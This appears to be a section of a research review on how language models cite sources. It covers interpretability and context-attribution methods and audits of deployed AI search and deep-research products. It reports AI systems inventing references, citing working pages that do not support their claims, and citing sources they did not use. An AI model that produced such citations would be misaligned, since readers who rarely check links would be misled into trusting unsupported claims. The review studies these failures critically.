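*How Do LLMs Cite?* examined the internal computations that lead Llama 3.1 8B to write a citation. The researchers asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question twice, once with a short relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a short irrelevant one. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

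They then used activation patching, which copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other. If copying a component from the relevant run makes the model cite the irrelevant document, that component contributes to the decision. The researchers measured the decision as the difference *D* between the model's raw scores for two possible next tokens, the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop:

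score = (*D* after patching − *D* irrelevant) / (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant)

Suppose *D* is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching a component raises *D* from −2 to 0.5, the score is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5, so that component restores half of the difference.

Many components in different layers contribute to citation, and the researchers found no single one that controls it. Citation is easier to disrupt than to restore. Disrupting one particular attention head (a component that moves information between words) removed more than 60% of the effect, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Early on, the model seems to mark the word "Uganda" in the question if the document also mentions it. Changing the activation at that word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation.

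If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, its internal representation of the answer should strongly influence the citation. The researchers found that this representation was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model may cite by matching names, in a process that runs while it writes the answer.

They could also control this behaviour. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. The absolute effect was much smaller with several documents. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

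The evidence covers one small model, short documents and one type of question. Patching finds the components involved but not the connections between them. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far that process overlaps with the one they studied. The irrelevant documents seem to have been about other subjects. If so, matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test.

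### Removing parts of the context

Other methods remove text from the model's input and measure how much less likely its statement becomes. The simplest version removes one unit at a time, such as a sentence:

effect of unit *i* = log *p*(statement | all the text) − log *p*(statement | the text without unit *i*)

This takes one extra run of the model for each unit. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer runs for a long text:

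1. A program splits the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes 32 copies of the text and removes each source from each copy with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, it records the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement, and converts it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), called the logit.
4. It fits the formula *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … to these logits, where *vᵢ* is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if not. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, and each remaining weight *wᵢ* is the score of its source.

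Suppose a model writes that the astronomer Marta Lind discovered a comet in 1931 and published its orbit in 1932. In the model's input, sentence A gives the discovery, sentence B gives the orbit, and sentence C lists the observatory's opening hours. Lind and the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentences present, with or without C | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
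| A and B | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| A only | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.31 | −0.8 |
| Neither | 0.06 | −2.8 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 3 whether or not B is present, and removing B lowers it by 2, so the scores are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Real texts can be almost as simple. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and 32 runs were enough to find them.

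SelfCite, the method of Chuang and colleagues, instead compares citations that the model has already proposed. The reward described in the previous section is the sum of two effects, called the probability drop and the probability hold:

drop = log *p*(statement | all the text) − log *p*(statement | the text without the cited sentences)

hold = log *p*(statement | only the cited sentences) − log *p*(statement | all the text)

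In the example, citing only A gives a drop of log(0.90 / 0.31) = 1.07 and a hold of log(0.55 / 0.90) = −0.49, so the reward is about 0.6. Citing both A and B gives a drop of 2.7 and a hold of 0, so the reward is 2.7 and SelfCite would choose to cite both.

On LongBench-Cite, ContextCite with 256 runs had a citation F1 of 68.9, about ten points below SelfCite's best result. These scores measure only whether the cited text supports the statement, so they show that measuring influence can help find supporting text but don't show that SelfCite's citations are more faithful.

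In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) remove documents to look for ones that a model cites without using or uses without citing. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method sets its threshold so that about half of the documents count as influential. They also didn't run this measurement across their full set of 7,405 questions.

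### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing one passage may have no effect if another contains the same fact. Suppose two pages give the year of Lind's discovery, and the model writes that year with a probability of 0.90 when it has both pages, 0.88 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Removing either page alone lowers the natural log of the probability by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 2.2. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found this problem in long visual documents with repeated facts. For 41% to 56% of the items, hiding only the expected evidence suggested that the model didn't need it, but hiding every copy changed the answer.

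The score is also low if the model already knew the fact or can get it from an earlier sentence in its answer. If the model has written that a man was born in 1990, it can work out that he is 34 without the source. Removing a sentence can also change what the next one means. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John instead.

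*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate what a model takes from the text from what it learned in training. In one version, each of *k* units gets a share of the total positive effect, and a unit counts as used if its share is at least 1/*k*. The largest share is always at least 1/*k*, so if removing even one unit lowers the probability slightly, the method labels at least one unit as used.

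Abbas and colleagues tested such methods against the results of their altered passages. Removing one passage at a time had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model (chance is 0.5), and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it with. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged about 0.79. Even these mostly detect whether the model had the number in memory, which doesn't show whether it answered from memory. Among claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could already produce without the passages, the AUROC fell to 0.65. If a product used this signal to warn readers, at least 55% of its warnings would be wrong.

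### How the size of the text affects the result

A long statement may have more than one origin. If a model takes the year of Lind's discovery from a passage but the year she published the orbit from memory, a citation for the whole sentence is only partly faithful. Splitting the sentence would give one faithful citation and one unfaithful one, so the measured rate of faithful citation depends on how finely statements are split into claims, as the rate of support does. Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem in their test by labelling only the number they changed.

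In their comparison of detection methods, measuring the passages' effect on only the disputed token gave an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the whole sentence. A sentence has about a dozen tokens, most of which provide no evidence of where the number came from. The improvement was statistically significant for only three of the six models, and it depends on knowing which token to examine. When the researchers scored every number in the answer instead, the AUROC for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

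How much text is removed also matters. For whole sentences in the answer, removing all the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.70, while removing one at a time gave 0.61. This is consistent with facts being repeated across passages, since removing all the passages also removes the copies.

In most of the evidence, single words are less reliable units than sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effect of removals less well with words than with sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of the same deletions on different models and found a median agreement of 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. But in a small test on 20 conversations, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that methods based on attention worked better with sentences, while one that samples groups of text worked better with words.

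These studies measure how well a method traces influence, not whether a model's own citations become more or less faithful when it cites sentences instead of paragraphs. The experiment on chunks of 1 to 32 sentences in the previous section scored only support. Neither of the planting studies reports results for different lengths of statement or passage. Khan and Bhuyan's lowest rate was on RAGTruth, which has longer answers, but its passages also come from the web instead of Wikipedia, so length may not be the reason. A direct test would keep the model, questions and documents the same, vary only the size of the claim or of the citable passage, and then change the cited fact to check whether the answer changes to match.

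## How reliable citations are in deployed systems, and whether readers check them

Most experiments on citation use models and documents that the researchers control, while audits of commercial products test the answers users receive. The first large audit with human judges took place in early 2023.

### The first large audit

Liu and colleagues, who defined citation recall and citation precision, used both measures to compare Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They gave each system 1,450 questions. About half were real Google queries, and the rest included Reddit questions, debate topics and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators compared the answers with the cited pages and rated how useful each answer seemed.

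| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences. Without YouChat, the average across the remaining three systems was 65%. Recall, the share of sentences that were fully supported, was also higher for Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for the essay questions (44.3%), which a single page can rarely answer.

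Among four systems, those with more precise citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, though so few systems are weak evidence for a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied heavily from their sources, which makes a sentence easy to support but doesn't ensure that it answers the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately.

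### Links that don't work

Newer audits distinguish three kinds of citation failure: the link doesn't work, the page is about something else, or the page is on topic but doesn't support the claim. A reader who clicks a citation will notice a dead link at once, but has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written financial research, has examples of the first and third failures. One report gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of the software company Ansys but cited a page that apparently never existed. Another claimed that the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the regulator's page on the case, which dates the closure to 3 November. Overall, *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that the citations failed to verify 10% to 20% of claims.

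In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured only whether links work. They first tested about 23,000 links from ten older systems, and 5.4% to 18.5% of them failed, depending on the system. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and classified it as invented if they found no copy. By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of each system's links were invented, though some of these pages may have existed without being archived.

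Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. It also produced almost three quarters of the deep-research agents' links, so its high rate largely explains why these agents seemed to have a larger share of invented links than ordinary search assistants (10.7% compared with 4.8%). The share for OpenAI's Deep Research was only 3.5%.

A second test covered 168,021 links from three newer models. The share of links that failed was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 17.4% on questions about health and medicine.

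Dead links are relatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

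In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested for all three failures. They ran 14 models in their own research agent on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
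|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI except the open GPT-OSS-120B, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the claims much less often, 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who only glances at the cited page would therefore miss the most common failure.

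However, the support scores may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence without a citation, even if the model had meant it only for the last one. The judge also had to reject uncertain cases, so it may have been too strict, like the judges in Leung and colleagues' test of citation verifiers.

A yes-or-no score also treats partial support as failure. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) counted partial support separately for 4,649 real papers and trial records that three open models had cited in answers to biomedical questions. One judge found that 37.4% of them supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it. A second judge found that 10.6% didn't support it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

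Onweller and colleagues also found that support fell as their agent did more research. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims, compared with 45.9% at ten calls and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80.0% at two calls to 57.9% at 150. Over 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suspect that the models had too much information to combine. Longer research may instead have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

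These scores are for first drafts. Chen and colleagues found that asking for revisions can lower citation support further.

### Audits of the products themselves

A model can cite differently when researchers call it directly than it does in the product built on it. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two on questions about mental health. GPT-5.4-mini, called directly, searched the web for only 50.3% of requests, and its English answers cited 21 websites in total, compared with 641 for ChatGPT's. The models from Google and Perplexity matched their products more closely. Onweller and colleagues' scores may therefore differ from what users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini experience.

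In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and deep-research systems and collected the answers from their live websites. A language model then compared every statement in an answer with every source listed for that answer. The table covers the five deep-research modes and GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

| Product | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
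|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The first column is a share of citations and the second a share of statements, so a product with a few good citations can score well on the first and badly on the second. Perplexity's two figures are still hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

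The exact rates are uncertain for other reasons too. The judge agreed only moderately with people on 100 test cases (a correlation of 0.62). About 15% of the cited pages were unavailable, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. The large gap between GPT-5 Deep Research and the other products is probably real, but smaller differences may not be.

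Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people. Oumi, a company that makes a support checker, tested them at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA questions, run in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

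In one case, the overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post had no date, a travel blog was vague, and a Wikipedia article gave both years.

With Gemini 3, the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared each claim only with the parts of a page that Google's links pointed to, so a claim with support elsewhere on the page would have failed. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

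None of these audits tests whether a product used the pages it cites, so they can't detect post-rationalization.

### Finding the original news article

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study published in the Columbia Journalism Review, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the news article an excerpt came from. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among its first three results.

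The tools often gave wrong answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Some made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee an accurate citation.

The test measures how well the tools identify and credit news articles, which matters to publishers, but not how often a cited page supports a claim. For example, citing a copy on another site counts as an error, even though the copy would support a claim as well as the original.

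### Invented references in published work

Invented references can also get past professional readers. Rao and colleagues mention that in 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2026, TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described a report by the consulting firm as full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, warned that hallucinated citations are becoming more common.

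Peer reviewers may also miss faulty citations. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. In the same survey, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they had cited unread papers suggested by an AI tool. The samples are small, and respondents may understate such habits.

### How often readers open the sources

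The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to a Pew passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Many searches also need no checking, so the 1% doesn't show how often people check a claim that matters to them.

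People rarely check citations, even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over references, which often opens a preview, more than they clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction averaged above 4 out of 5 for most assistants, including some with poor references. With only 12 participants, the differences between assistants are unreliable.

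### Whether citations raise trust regardless of quality

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to test how citations affect their trust in ChatGPT's answers. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. The links were either the top Google results for the answer or random links taken from other people's questions.

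Citations raised trust even when the links were random, though less than when they were relevant. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Checking meant hovering over a link to see its web address, so this figure doesn't show that anyone read a page.

When participants checked random links, the benefit disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who checked links also tended to give lower ratings. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the links may have caused the doubts.

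The experiment compared related links with unrelated ones, but nobody confirmed that the related pages supported the answers, so it doesn't show how people react to a page on the right topic that lacks the claimed fact. That was the main failure in Onweller and colleagues' audit, and readers could seldom detect it from the web address alone.

### Making sources easier to check

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) present an interface that shows readers the evidence in small steps. Clicking a cited sentence splits it into smaller claims. For each claim, the reader sees how many passages across all the answer's sources support or contradict it, and can then read short excerpts. Another click opens the paper at the right passage, with an explanation of how it relates to the claim. If the passage relies on another study, the reader can often open excerpts from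 that study too.

The researchers tested the new interface with 15 graduate and medical students. Each student spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with the new interface and ten minutes on another claim with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers. Both tools had the same sources. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence, and a grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims.

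| Quality of the rewritten claim | New interface | ChatDOC |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specific evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Specific description of the effect | 3.93 | 2.60 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

The first five differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the amount of evidence was not (*p* = 0.09). The students also recognised more of the evidence after using the new interface, answering 51.3% of questions about it correctly, compared with 17.3% after using ChatDOC. However, the researchers chose the questions from the evidence that the new interface displayed, which gave it an advantage.

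The students opened a median of 20 excerpts in their sources, far more than people checked in the studies of ordinary use. But reviewing the evidence was their task, and all of them had experience with academic papers. The study doesn't show whether people who normally ignore citations would use such an interface. It also tested all the features together, so it is unclear whether the smaller claims, the excerpts or the explanations helped most. The prototype is too slow for a commercial product, and the researchers had to find some of the secondary sources by hand.
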